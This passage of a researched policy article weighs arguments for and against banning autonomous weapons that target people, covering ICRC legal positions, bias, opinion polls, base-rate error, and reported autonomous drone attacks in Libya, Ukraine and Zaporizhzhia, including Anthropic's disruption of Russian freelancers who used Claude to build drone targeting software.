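Heyns and Stop Killer Robots also disagree about weapons sent after a particular person. Heyns imagines an enemy commander in a building full of civilians. The law might allow an air force to flatten the building, but a small robot could go in, recognise the commander and kill nobody else. He thinks humans could keep meaningful control over such an attack, because they chose the target and the robot strikes soon after they release it, although he would still forbid the weapon if the danger of abuse were too great. The robot might not count as an AWS under the ICRC's definition. Stop Killer Robots wants to prohibit sensor-based weapons that target people even under meaningful human control, including those that seek out a particular person.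 Its ban would therefore rule out Heyns's robot even where the law still allowed the air force to bomb the building.

### The people a profile may misread

A target profile for people has to rely on outward signs, which do not mean the same thing for everyone. Article 36 drew on "signature strikes", in which drone crews attacked groups of unidentified men because they showed characteristics associated with terrorists. Humans made the decisions in those strikes, but critics found that the categories disadvantaged civilian men of "military age". An autonomous weapon with a similar profile would apply the same assumption in every attack. Stop Killer Robots warns that profiles might also use race, and that error rates may be higher for historically marginalised groups.

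Autonomous weapons could also misjudge disabled people. A man who cannot lift his arms cannot make the usual gesture of surrender, someone who is deaf may not react to a warning, and a sensor might mistake a crutch for a rifle. A soldier can make the same errors, but can also look again or call out.

IHL already forbids adverse distinctions between protected people on grounds such as race and sex. The advocacy group Article 36 argues that an army would need a reasonable and objective justification for treating people differently, particularly on the basis of traits such as sex, which people cannot change as easily as they can take off a badge. It doubts that armies could provide this justification when the software is opaque and companies and armies keep it secret.

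Unlike the argument from dignity, the argument from bias depends on how well the technology works. Soldiers have prejudices too, and engineers can at least test software on thousands of images and correct it. If a profile were less biased than the average soldier, the argument would favour the machine. Article 36 dismisses such promises as "imaginary techno-fixes" and objects that they treat moral judgement as a calculation. Article 36 is right that nobody should make policy based on software that does not exist. But this supports keeping anti-personnel AWS out of use only until someone shows that they work fairly, so a permanent ban needs one of the other arguments.

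### What surveys of public opinion show

Public opinion has some legal relevance because of the Martens Clause, which dates from 1899. Where no treaty covers a case, the clause leaves civilians and combatants under the protection of the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of the public conscience". Lawyers disagree about whether a weapon can be unlawful on this ground alone. Human Rights Watch says it arguably can, and cites polls as evidence of the public conscience. The ICRC, more cautiously, says that public opinion does not necessarily equal public conscience.

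Most of the polls it collected found opposition. In the largest, which Ipsos published in 2017, 56% of 11,500 respondents in 25 countries opposed autonomous weapons and 24% supported them. Russians were the most opposed, at 69%, although their government later resisted binding rules. Opposition was lowest in India (31%), China (36%) and the United States (45%).

Several researchers also asked about remote-controlled weapons, to find out whether people object to autonomy or to military robots in general. In a 2011 study by Moon, Danielson and Van der Loos, 81% of respondents rejected autonomous weapons and 10% accepted them, while 53% rejected remote-controlled drones and 35% accepted them. The Open Roboethics Initiative surveyed about 1,000 people from 49 countries in 2015, and 71% preferred that their own military use remote-controlled weapons rather than autonomous ones. If attacked, 60%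 would rather it be by remote-controlled weapons. This preference is evidence for the dignity argument because it suggests that many people care how an attacker selects them, even if they may die either way.

Soldiers seem to share the unease. Human Rights Watch cites a 2013 survey of Americans in which 68% of those with an opinion opposed fully autonomous weapons, as did 73% of active-duty military personnel. A 2017 study found similar concern about the loss of human dignity among the American public and the Dutch defence ministry's military and civilian staff. However, the ministry's staff rated autonomous and remote-controlled weapons as equally "fair".

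Poll results depend a good deal on the question. In the Open Roboethics survey, 67% said that all types of autonomous weapon should be banned, but 85% opposed their use for "offensive purposes". Human Rights Watch reports that 56% opposed developing and using them in a 2015 international survey of 1,002 people, which appears to be the same poll with a slightly different count of countries. The most common reason for opposition in that survey was that humans should always make life-and-death decisions, but only 34% of all respondents gave it. None of these questions was specifically about weapons that target people, so the polls support a ban on those weapons only indirectly.

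The political scientist Michael Horowitz ran two survey experiments with Americans and reported in *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) that opposition to autonomous weapons depended on context. Respondents were significantly more willing to develop them when told that other countries or armed groups were doing so. Finland and its neighbours gave a similar reason for leaving the landmine treaty.

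## 2021: the Red Cross asks for a ban, and its legal reasons

In 2018 the ICRC wrote only that ethical concerns were "perhaps" enough to rule out anti-personnel autonomous weapons. On 12 May 2021 the ICRC (2021) recommended a treaty that would ban them.

The ICRC first raised concerns about autonomous weapons publicly in 2011, and from 2015 it urged states to agree on international limits. It suggested several kinds, such as limits on targets, on how long the weapon operates and on where an army could use it, but left open whether these should be law, policy standards or shared practice. In 2021 it called for legally binding limits, including two outright prohibitions. It still welcomed political declarations, technical standards and national moratoria as additions to a treaty.

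Human Rights Watch's *International Committee of the Red Cross Backs Killer Robot Ban* called the decision a possible turning point, because every arms treaty adopted in recent decades had the ICRC's support and participation. That support has not been enough by itself, and the ICRC was still calling for binding rules in November 2026.

### What the ICRC recommended

One prohibition would cover AWS whose effects the user cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain, whatever their targets. Every AWS is unpredictable to some degree, because the user does not know what will set it off, so the prohibition's scope depends heavily on the word "sufficiently". The ICRC was mainly concerned with software that nobody can interpret and software that keeps learning during use. A commander who cannot tell what would trigger a strike cannot direct the weapon at a military objective, and customary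 law already forbids weapons that cannot be so directed. This prohibition would therefore mostly spell out existing law. The ICRC's 2025 position paper names weapons that incorporate machine learning as likely examples, along with certain swarms. Taken literally, that could include many modern AWS that attack only tanks, so negotiators would have to settle how much understanding is enough.

The other prohibition would cover AWS "designed or used to apply force against persons". It makes no exception for accurate weapons, short missions or places without civilians. Because it refers to force rather than killing, it would also cover a weapon meant only to injure. The ICRC based it on the ethical concerns from its 2018 report and on the significant risk that protected civilians or soldiers who are *hors de combat* would trigger a strike.

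All other AWS would remain legal within limits on their targets, on the duration, area and scale of their use, and on the situations in which armies use them. A human would also have to supervise them and be able to switch them off in time. Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, explained the need for such limits in a speech to diplomats, *We must decide what role we want human beings to play*. He imagined a weapon that mistakes civilian buses for troop transports and starts striking every bus over a wide area, while its user has no way to stop it.

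In 2021 the ICRC offered some of these limits only as examples. It suggested limits on targets, "such as" confining AWS to objects that are military by nature. By 2025 it was writing that new rules must include this restriction. It also asked for a limit on the number of strikes, and for a self-destruct or self-neutralisation mechanism wherever human supervision is not feasible.

Most of these limits described what armies were already doing. As far as the ICRC knew in 2021, landmines were the only AWS being used against people. But remote-controlled "sentry guns" at certain borders and military bases already selected human targets themselves and needed an operator only to authorise fire. Removing the need for authorisation would take only a software upgrade or a change of doctrine, and companies had already offered versions without it.

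### Why a tank is different from a soldier

The 2021 position gave the legal argument in a few paragraphs. The ICRC set it out fully in its October 2025 position paper, and by March 2026 had reissued the paper with an executive summary and small edits.

The argument builds on the ICRC's view that a commander has to judge every possible strike when activating the weapon. That is feasible only if the targets' legal status is likely to be the same when the weapon fires. Tanks, warships and military radars meet this condition because they are military by nature, so a tank that is a lawful target at activation will almost certainly still be one two hours later.

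Many other objects are lawful targets only for a time. The ICRC mentions a hotel that temporarily houses troops and a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross. Once the troops leave, the hotel is a civilian building again, although it looks the same to a sensor. For the bridge, the attacker also has to know whether the enemy intends to cross it. A person's status can change even faster, since a soldier can be wounded or surrender within seconds, and a civilian can join the fighting and then leave it.

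The difference between tanks and people is one of degree. A tank crew can surrender too, and a weapon that identifies the tank by its shape and heat will not detect the surrender. The ICRC claims only that the status of such objects varies less and that they are easier to tell apart from civilian ones.

The ICRC's argument combines a problem for the commander with a problem for the sensor. A commander who activates the weapon at two o'clock cannot know that a soldier who is still fighting will be wounded at ten past. The sensor takes its readings just before the strike, so in principle it could detect such a change, but in practice that depends on what the change looks like from outside.

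### What a sensor can and cannot detect

A camera can sometimes pick up signs that a person belongs to an army, such as a uniform, a helmet or an object shaped like a rifle. Michael Schmitt, a legal scholar who opposes a ban, points out in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law: A Reply to the Critics* (2013) that modern sensors can also measure size and speed, identify materials, pick up sounds and intercept radio signals. He suggests that they could recognise a child, who is much less likely to be a fighter. But no sensor detects membership of an armed force directly. Guerrillas often wear ordinary clothes, and in some countries many civilians carry guns.

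Sensors can help show that a civilian has joined the fighting in obvious cases, because they can detect a muzzle flash or a rocket launch. They are much less useful when whether someone is taking part depends on their purpose, as with the thief at the military base, or on what an act will lead to. A man carrying a crate may be bringing ammunition to a gun crew or food to his family. The end of participation is also hard to detect, since someone who has stopped fighting may still be holding a rifle.

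Engineers could train software to recognise raised hands, but the law does not require any particular gesture to surrender. The ICRC compares a soldier who lays down a weapon and raises his hands with one who is about to shoulder a weapon and attack. In sensor data, the two movements could look alike.

Wounds are even harder to recognise. The ICRC describes soldiers who lie unconscious, gesture incoherently from pain, or move towards the enemy's line to surrender and get medical care. A thermal camera shows an unconscious soldier as a warm, motionless body. A sniper lying in wait or a sleeping soldier may look the same, and both are lawful targets. Someone crawling towards the enemy's line may be seeking help or preparing to throw a grenade.

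An army that used weapons unable to recognise any of these signs might also break the rule against "denial of quarter" (fighting on the basis that there shall be no survivors), which Article 36 noted in its 2019 briefing. The ICRC thinks using anti-personnel AWS could violate this rule, especially in swarms, because they might keep striking soldiers who were already *hors de combat*. It adds that this would depend on the circumstances and on how the army used them.

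The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires attackers to presume that a person is a civilian if there is doubt. Schmitt reads this rule as forbidding an attack when the doubt would make a reasonable attacker hesitate. He argues that software could estimate how likely a target is to be lawful, and that an operator could program how much doubt is acceptable. He concedes that choosing this level would be difficult, because a reasonable attacker tolerates more doubt on a "hot" battlefield than in a calm area.

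The ICRC replies that these assessments are qualitative and that nobody can reduce them to numbers in a target profile. This somewhat overstates the contrast, since soldiers also act on rough probabilities, even if they never put a figure on them. A better objection to Schmitt's proposal is that the operator has to set the level before knowing the situation in which the weapon will apply it.

Even if a sensor classified everyone correctly, an attack could still be disproportionate, because the harm to civilians and the military advantage both depend on when and where the weapon fires. Killing a sentry may be useful just before an assault but nearly pointless after the enemy has withdrawn. Several states say that commanders should weigh the advantage of an attack as a whole. The ICRC accepts this for strikes with a common objective, such as attacks on several radars in one air-defence system.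 That approach would be harder to justify for strikes on individual soldiers who happen to pass by over two hours.

The rules on precautions can even require an army to choose a different weapon. Suppose a commander could use either an AWS that fires too quickly for anyone to intervene or a remotely piloted drone whose pilot could hold fire if a child walked into view. The ICRC thinks the law may then oblige the commander to use the drone. This duty would limit the use of AWS without a new treaty, but only where an alternative is feasible, and the drone may not be if the enemy has jammed its radio link.

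### A worked example: 95% accuracy in a crowd

Even a fairly accurate weapon could hit mostly civilians if there were few fighters among them. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that an area has 20 fighters and 980 civilians, and that software classifies 95% of each group correctly. It would correctly flag 19 fighters and wrongly flag 5% of the civilians, which is 49 people. If the weapon attacked everyone flagged, it would hit about five civilians for every two fighters.

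If *p* is the share of fighters in the area, the share of fighters among the people flagged is 0.95*p* / (0.95*p* + 0.05(1 − *p*)). This second share varies greatly with *p*, even though the software stays the same.

| Fighters among 1,000 people | Fighters flagged | Civilians flagged | Fighters as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
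| 900 | 855 | 5 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 950 | 0 | 100% |

The objection is therefore strong in a town where a few fighters live among civilians, but it hardly applies at a front line that civilians have left. Better software would also weaken it. With 20 fighters in the crowd, engineers would have to cut the error rate for civilians from 5% to about 0.1% for 95% of the people flagged to be fighters. If they instead added a second, equally accurate check whose mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, 88% of the people flagged by both would be fighters, up from 28% with one check. But the mistakes would often be related, because both checks may mistake a farmer's spade for a rifle.

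A human sniper who judged 95% of people correctly, and shot everyone who seemed to be a fighter, would also kill mostly civilians in this crowd. A sensible sniper would wait for much stronger evidence before firing. A designer could make an AWS more cautious in the same way, though it would then miss more fighters. So the example is not an objection to machines in particular. But a commander who knows that a weapon is 95% accurate cannot tell how many civilians it will hit without also knowing who is in the area, and that may change after the weapon is activated.

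Even an area without civilians may contain people whom the law protects. After a bombardment, for example, 20 of the 200 soldiers there might be unconscious or trying to surrender. Software that recognises 95% of soldiers but cannot tell who is *hors de combat* would flag 190 people, about 19 of them protected. The 100% in the last row of the table would be correct only if every fighter were still fighting.

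### The case that existing law is enough

The United States, Russia and Israel oppose binding rules, arguing that existing humanitarian law is sufficient, as Le Poidevin (2026) reported in *US and Russia to oppose talks on limiting autonomous weapons*. Schmitt made a detailed legal case for this view in 2013, in reply to Human Rights Watch's first report.

Schmitt's main point is that the law distinguishes unlawful weapons from unlawful uses of lawful weapons. Biological weapons are unlawful even against enemy troops, while a rifle is lawful although a soldier can commit a crime with it. Schmitt also cites the Scud missiles that Iraq launched in the 1990–91 Gulf War. They were too inaccurate to hit a particular military target in a city, so firing them at cities was illegal. But Iraq could lawfully have used them against troops in open desert, so the missile was not an unlawful weapon.

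Schmitt argues that the same reasoning applies to AWS. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature only if there are no circumstances, given its intended use, in which an army could use it discriminately. Even an AWS that could not tell a civilian from a combatant would pass this test if its range or programming kept it in an area without civilians. His examples are an attack on tanks in a remote desert and the use of such weapons from warships on the high seas, far from shipping routes. An anti-personnel AWS meant for cities would already be illegal if it could not reliably distinguish civilians from combatants. On this view, a ban is unnecessary for weapons that cannot comply with the law, and banning those that can would rule out uses that might harm fewer civilians.

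Schmitt also argues that humans do not always judge more reliably than machines. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner they believed was descending to attack, although the ship's computers correctly showed it climbing. In 1994 American fighter pilots passed close to two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, mistook them for Iraqi aircraft and shot them down. The law requires attackers to act reasonably, not perfectly, and Schmitt sees no reason to demand more of an autonomous weapon.

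Schmitt thought proportionality was a bigger difficulty, but not insurmountable. Armed forces already have a standard procedure for estimating likely civilian harm, based on a weapon's precision, its blast and the buildings nearby, and software could do something similar. Military advantage is harder to calculate, and Schmitt doubted that machines would soon be able to assess it well. Instead, a human could set a low limit in advance on the civilian harm acceptable for destroying a tank, and adjust it as the battle changed. An operator who launched the weapon into a situation where excessive harm was likely would still be responsible.

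The US government bases its case on similar principles. The United States' *Agenda item 5(a)* (2020), a statement to the GGE, denied that IHL contains a requirement for "human control" as such. In the American view, the law requires armies to use weapons in accordance with distinction, proportionality and precautions. The statement suggested precautions for AWS, including warnings to ships and civil aircraft, monitoring, and self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanisms. It also proposed that states first clarify what existing law requires, because their disagreement about new rules might come from reading that law differently. The United States' *Agenda item 5(e)* (2020), from the same session, argued that states should pursue the technology's humanitarian benefits as well as reduce its risks.

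This has remained the American position. In March 2026 the US delegation rejected the term "human control" in a draft text and proposed "good faith human judgement and care", according to *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article by two researchers for the Lieber Institute at the US military academy. A Pentagon directive issued in 2012 and updated in 2023 requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level is meant to vary, so a system that defends against incoming drones may need less human input than a munition circling over a city. The United States also argues that a fixed standard would put it at a disadvantage against enemies who ignored that standard.

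The ICRC's 2021 paper lists the military advantages that proponents claim for AWS: they can react faster than a person, close off an area without soldiers to guard it, keep attacking after the enemy jams communications, and operate in larger numbers because strikes don't need an operator. An army that gave up anti-personnel AWS would lose these advantages against enemy infantry, even where no civilians were nearby.

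Governments that rely on existing law also point to weapons reviews. Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol, from which the British advocacy group takes its name, requires a state to check whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States has not joined that treaty, but its own policy requires such reviews and realistic testing. In *Autonomous Weapons* (2020), Charles Trumbull, a State Department lawyer writing in a personal capacity, set out how the principles of IHL should apply to weapons with significant autonomy. According to The Regulatory Review's *Autonomous Weapons Under International Humanitarian Law*, he considers existing law flexible enough to cover them.

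The law professor Valentin Jeutner agrees that existing law, both on when states may use force and on how they may fight, already regulates autonomous weapons comprehensively. But his forthcoming chapter, whose abstract appears in the Legal Theory Blog's *Jeutner on the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons* (2026), adds that these weapons change how humans make decisions, which leaves open whether stricter rules are necessary. Someone can therefore reject the idea of a legal gap and still support a treaty. Jeutner also doubts the dignity argument, because a death caused by an autonomous weapon is not necessarily more undignified than the same death from a human-operated weapon. He warns that attention to the new weapons can obscure the violence that the law already permits.

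### The ICRC's reply

In its paper, the ICRC derives most of its proposals from existing rules and says that a rigorous weapons review should already lead a state to adopt many of the limits it wants. But states disagree about what those rules require. A state that thinks an attack begins when the weapon is activated may find the weapon unlawful, while one that thinks the attack begins when the sensor finds a target may approve it. Because each state reviews its own weapons, the review procedure does not resolve this disagreement, but a treaty could.

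Reviewers also have to be able to predict what the weapon will do. The ICRC says that a state has to review a weapon again if its software learns in a way that changes how it selects or attacks targets. That would be hard during a war, particularly if the software changed in the middle of an operation.

Schmitt's desert example seems to show that a total ban would prohibit some lawful attacks. The ICRC accepts that weapons treaties can do this. It notes that states have weighed each weapon's military usefulness against its risks, and have never limited such treaties to weapons that no one could use lawfully. An army could have laid anti-personnel mines in an empty, well-guarded stretch of desert without breaking the general rules of IHL, but the parties to the landmine treaty gave up that option too.

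This is a sound reply to the claim that a single lawful use defeats a ban, but it does not establish that a ban on anti-personnel AWS strikes the right balance. That depends on how valuable the lawful uses are and how often armies would keep to them once they had the weapon. The ICRC's wording leaves this question open. It says it is "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" without a significant risk of violations, which is weaker than saying that every use would be illegal.

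The ICRC also objects to the claim that AWS could follow the law better than humans. Humans are responsible for the attack in either case, so it says the proper comparison is between people who choose their targets and people who use weapons without choosing specific targets. It adds that AWS make precision worse, because their users know less about what they will hit. This comparison is fair, but it does not settle which method kills fewer civilians. The crew of the *Vincennes* chose a specific target but misidentified it. An AWS might hit its targets more accurately even though its user knew less about them, and only evidence from tests and actual use could show which effect was larger.

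States could meet much of the legal objection by allowing anti-personnel AWS only in small areas without civilians, for short periods and under supervision. These are roughly the conditions the ICRC would set for weapons that attack tanks. If the conditions held, the danger to civilians would be small. The legal case for a total ban would then depend mostly on wounded or surrendering soldiers, who would still be in the area and whom no one can reliably describe in a target profile. An operator who could recognise them and stop each strike in time would reduce the danger to them, but such close supervision would remove much of the speed and independence that make the weapon attractive. The ethical arguments for a ban would still apply even if engineers found a reliable way to identify these soldiers.

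The ICRC also does not want to wait to see how well such limits work. Schmitt called a ban premature in 2013 because no fully autonomous weapon had yet gone beyond the design stage. The ICRC draws the opposite conclusion from the history of blinding lasers, and says a prohibition on anti-personnel AWS would be most effective if states agreed on it before anyone developed them. Its paper described AWS as still being used against objects rather than people, and this part of its case depends on that description being accurate.

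## 2020 to 2026: reported attacks on people by autonomous weapons

In 2025, the ICRC believed that, landmines aside, armies were still using autonomous weapons only against objects. Three reported episodes bear on whether it was right: the fighting around Tripoli in 2020, a Ukrainian test near Bakhmut in 2024 that became public only in June 2026, and a Russian strike on the city of Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. In each case, it is hard to establish whether software or a person picked the target.

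### Libya, 2020

In spring 2020, the forces of Libya's UN-backed government, with Turkish weapons and advisers, drove the army of Khalifa Haftar back from Tripoli. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which investigated breaches of the arms embargo, wrote that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's retreating troops and supply convoys. It attributed these attacks to remotely piloted aircraft or to lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target and explodes. According to the Panel, the autonomous weapons could attack without a data link to an operator.

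Stop Killer Robots' *Response to report of killer robots in Libya* went further than the Panel's text by treating this as proof that autonomous weapons had been used to hunt people. The Panel gives no date or place for any attack by a Kargu-2, identifies no victim, and does not describe the instructions operators gave the weapons before launch. Its table of embargo violations dates the discovery of the Kargu-2 in Libya to 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began. Some press reports applied the Panel's phrase "significant casualties" to Haftar's troops, but in the original it refers to his air-defence systems.

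It is also unclear whether any autonomous attacks were against people. The Panel counted "other loitering munitions" among the autonomous weapons, and its list of arms deliveries to the government side includes the Harpy, an Israeli munition that homes in on radar signals. Some of the attacks could therefore have been on radars. But the Kargu-2's manufacturer, STM, advertised that the weapon could attack a "vehicle, person etc.", so it was at least meant to be able to select people.

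The Panel's sources are another weakness. Theatrum Belli's *Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye* points out that the fighting and the pandemic forced the Panel to work mostly from a distance, using testimony and social media material. It is hard to see how anyone without equipment to intercept the drones' radio signals could have established that they were flying without an operator. Aviation Week's *UN* traced the claim to a single confidential source, but the footnote citing that source follows a different sentence, about the jamming of Haftar's drones, so the source for the sentence on autonomy is uncertain.

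Turkey denied the claim. Turkish military sources told Al-Monitor (*Turkish drone sets international buzz over killer robots*, 2021) that the Kargu-2 had been used in combat in Libya several times, but that it flew itself only as far as the target area, where operators on the ground decided whether to strike. The EurAsian Times reported that STM's chief executive also insisted that an operator presses a button to attack. In TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*, Ismail Demir, then head of Turkey's defence procurement agency, ruled out an autonomous attack but acknowledged that the capability was technically possible. All of these sources had an obvious interest in denying the claim.

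Independent experts disagreed about how to read the Panel's report. Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case in the ICRC's online casebook, reprints an article from The Verge that quotes two of them. The drone researcher Zachary Kallenborn thought the Panel had heavily implied that machine learning selected the targets. Jack McDonald of King's College London thought the Kargu-2 could work that way, but saw no proof that it had. He added that howitzers and long-range missiles were also in use, which makes it harder to attribute deaths to any one weapon. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the Panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone. The Libyan case is decent evidence that a weapon able to select people had reached a battlefield, but it does little to show that the weapon selected anyone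 there.

### The test near Bakhmut, 2024

The claim about Bakhmut comes from someone on the side that used the weapon. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who owns a Ukrainian drone company, described the test to New Scientist, which published the story on 10 June 2026, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* reported that he was speaking at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy.

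By his account, a team launched ten quadcopters towards the Russian lines and then switched them to what he called "Terminator mode". In this mode, the onboard software searched a defined area and attacked the targets it found, according to Smith in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reports in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that at least two soldiers died. *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, around mid-2024.

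Humans chose the area and the time and decided that the drones should attack whatever they found there, but they did not choose the individual soldiers. In AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*, Kokhanovskyy says the drones had no video feed or other connection, so nobody could have called off a strike. He also says that "everything that will be found there in this particular area will be dead". If that is literally true, the drones would have attacked a soldier who was trying to surrender.

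This is the clearest reported example of an anti-personnel AWS other than a mine, but the only public evidence is Kokhanovskyy's account. He sells drones, so he had an incentive to publicise a lethal new capability, whereas the Turkish officials had the opposite incentive. Still, he was in a position to know, and he was attributing to his own side something that many governments consider unlawful or immoral.

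The lack of a video feed also limits what anyone could prove. Whoever counted the dead must have used another method, and a body does not show what the software detected before the weapon struck. Small Wars Journal and Smith both make their conclusions conditional on the claim being confirmed. Kokhanovskyy says his company has not repeated the test.

### Zaporizhzhia, July 2026

The strike on Zaporizhzhia, a city in south-eastern Ukraine, is much better documented. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone exploded near a petrol station there. РБК-Україна's *Росія вдарила по заправці у Запоріжжі, є загиблі і поранені* reported two dead and nine wounded the same day, and the death toll later rose to three. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) names the dead, all civilians, as Tetiana Bubynets (19), Oleksiy Svirin (41) and Roman Karpiy (48).

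Seven weeks later The New York Times reported that the drone had been flying without a human operator. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of that investigation, Ukrainian experts think operators programmed the drone, a cheap fixed-wing model called the Molniya, to fly to a particular petrol station. Once it was close, the software was supposed to pick the final target itself. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, reports that developers had trained the software to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get round a nearby building, hit a wall and exploded, scattering shrapnel, before it reached the tanks.

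There is good evidence that nobody was steering the drone that killed the three people. Investigators found cameras in the wreckage of the Molniya drones but no antennas for communicating with an operator. The drone was flying in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting. The missing antennas show that nobody could intervene after launch, but they do not show what the operators had loaded beforehand, such as a picture of one particular tank. Katola (2026) reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* that the recovered software was unencrypted and that investigators could read the object-recognition code, which they said showed which kinds of target the drone would look for.

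Most of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials, who represent one side in the war. They let the American reporters inspect and photograph the wreckage of two similar drones. But the newspaper's article does not show the remains of the one that exploded near the petrol station, so the claim about that drone depends more on the Ukrainian investigators. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these are the first deaths Russia has caused without a human in the loop.

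Even if every detail is correct, the software was searching for propane tanks and did not select the three people killed when the weapon crashed on the way. A missile aimed at a fixed point could have hit the same wall and killed them too. On this evidence, the strike used an AWS against an object, so a ban on anti-personnel AWS would not have covered it. The ICRC's wider proposals would have covered it, because they would limit the remaining AWS to objects that are military by nature, which excludes a civilian petrol station.

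It is debatable whether the drone was an AWS, since humans had chosen the petrol station and the software only had to select which part of it to hit. Castellanos-Jankiewicz rightly argues that the operators selected "a target category, not a victim", but they also selected the place, which left much less to the software than in the Bakhmut test. Such a weapon becomes more like an ordinary guided missile the more precisely its operators fix the location.

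### Anthropic's report on Russian drone software

Less than three weeks after the New York Times investigation, another story about autonomous Russian drones appeared, and the two are easy to confuse. It came from *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. The report covers misuse of Anthropic's models that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including weapons development.

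The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) reports that a small group of Russian freelancers used Claude to write and test software for a swarm of exploding drones. The software could select targets, including a class labelled "person", and order a detonation without human involvement. The developers said the Russian defence ministry and state research bodies funded them, but Anthropic could not verify this. It concluded that the group did both civilian and military work and was not directly part of the Russian government, and then blocked the accounts.

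The Insider does not link this software to the drones in Zaporizhzhia or to any other attack. Ukraine says Russia had been testing autonomous drones in the city since May 2026, the month the group began this work with Claude, but the matching dates are not evidence of a connection. In one respect, the Anthropic case is more relevant to a ban on anti-personnel AWS than the petrol station strike is, because these developers explicitly wanted software that would treat people as targets. But the case is evidence only that someone was developing such a weapon, not that anyone used it.

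### Why jamming encourages autonomy

The pilot of an ordinary drone needs a radio link to receive video and send commands. A jammer drowns out these signals with noise, so the pilot may lose the video, the controls or both. According to the UN Panel, a Turkish jamming system in Libya neutralised Haftar's armed drones and small reconnaissance drones.

Smith had earlier examined systems that could navigate by themselves, keep operating under jamming and complete a strike, but only after a person had chosen the target. Meduza says that Russia and Ukraine have used machine vision at scale only to lock on to a target that an operator has already picked.

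But the operator can choose a target from the drone's video only if the link still works when the drone is close enough for the target to be visible. If the enemy jams the link during that part of the flight, an army can still attack a building by setting its location before launch. Soldiers and vehicles move, so to attack them the army has to use a different weapon or let the software choose the target.

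This makes the human supervision that the ICRC wants hardest to maintain where autonomy is most useful. Castellanos-Jankiewicz adds that after a mission under jamming, it may be impossible to verify what the drone detected or attacked. If something went wrong, investigators could examine only the decisions made before launch.

### Sentry guns

Jamming gives armies much less reason to automate fixed sentry guns than weapons that move. Sentry guns stand at a border or around a military base and use sensors to detect people who approach. Because the guns do not move, a cable can connect them to their operators, and radio jamming does not block signals sent by cable.

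In 2021 the ICRC knew of no sentry gun in use that fired at people without an operator's approval. The Libyan, Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia reports all concern drones, so they do not show such a gun in use. An outside observer would have difficulty identifying one, because a gun that fires after an operator presses a button looks the same as one that fires by itself.

### How common these weapons are

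In its November 2026 report on the Geneva talks, which ABC News carried, the Associated Press cited activists as saying that armed drones able to strike targets independently had been deployed in a few instances but not widely. Campaigners for a treaty have little reason to understate the danger, which makes the statement more credible, although it also suits their argument that governments still have time to act.

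Some reports from Ukraine suggest wider use. Three days before the petrol station strike, Костенко (2026), in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*, cited a Ukrainian commentator on drone warfare known as "Flash" as saying that Russian forces had begun to use an autonomous version of the Molniya on a mass scale in Zaporizhzhia. This need not contradict the Associated Press, since an army can send many drones at one city without deploying them widely across the front. "Autonomous" can also mean either that a drone finds its own way to a chosen petrol station or that it searches a field for people, and there is much less evidence of the second kind.

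A more worrying claim concerns another Russian drone, the V2U. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025), an entry in a database of AI incidents, says that the drone can search for and attack targets without a radio link and has attacked groups of people, including at markets. If this is accurate, Russia was using AWS against people before the ICRC published its paper in October 2025. But the entry is an AI-generated summary of a news article, which is too weak a basis for such a serious claim. The claim also fits poorly with the experts' belief that the Zaporizhzhia deaths were the first that Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

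Mykhailo Fedorov, a former Ukrainian defence minister, said that Ukraine's forces were also testing AI that selects its own targets in Russian-annexed Crimea. Meduza noted in August 2026 that there had been no reports of deaths from those attacks.

Mines still harm far more people than any of these drones. Landmine Monitor counted more than 3,600 people harmed by mines in 2024. The Bakhmut and Zaporizhzhia reports together describe at least five deaths, and the software apparently selected a person in only two of them. The true number could be higher, because most autonomous attacks would be hard to recognise.

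Autonomous attacks are hard to verify because, as Kallenborn explained in 2021, autonomy is a matter of programming, so a Kargu-2 that selects its own target looks exactly like one that an operator controls. The explosion also tends to destroy the evidence. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia were lucky that some drones failed to detonate and that their software was unencrypted. Even readable code may show only what a weapon could do, not why it struck in a particular case. For that, investigators would need the weapon's own records, which the army that used it would usually have little reason to share.

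Kallenborn also predicted that the first battlefield use of autonomous weapons would not be announced in a press release. The Bakhmut test stayed out of the news for about two years, until a manufacturer discussed it at a press event.

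## 2022 to September 2026: what happened to the ban in the states' draft

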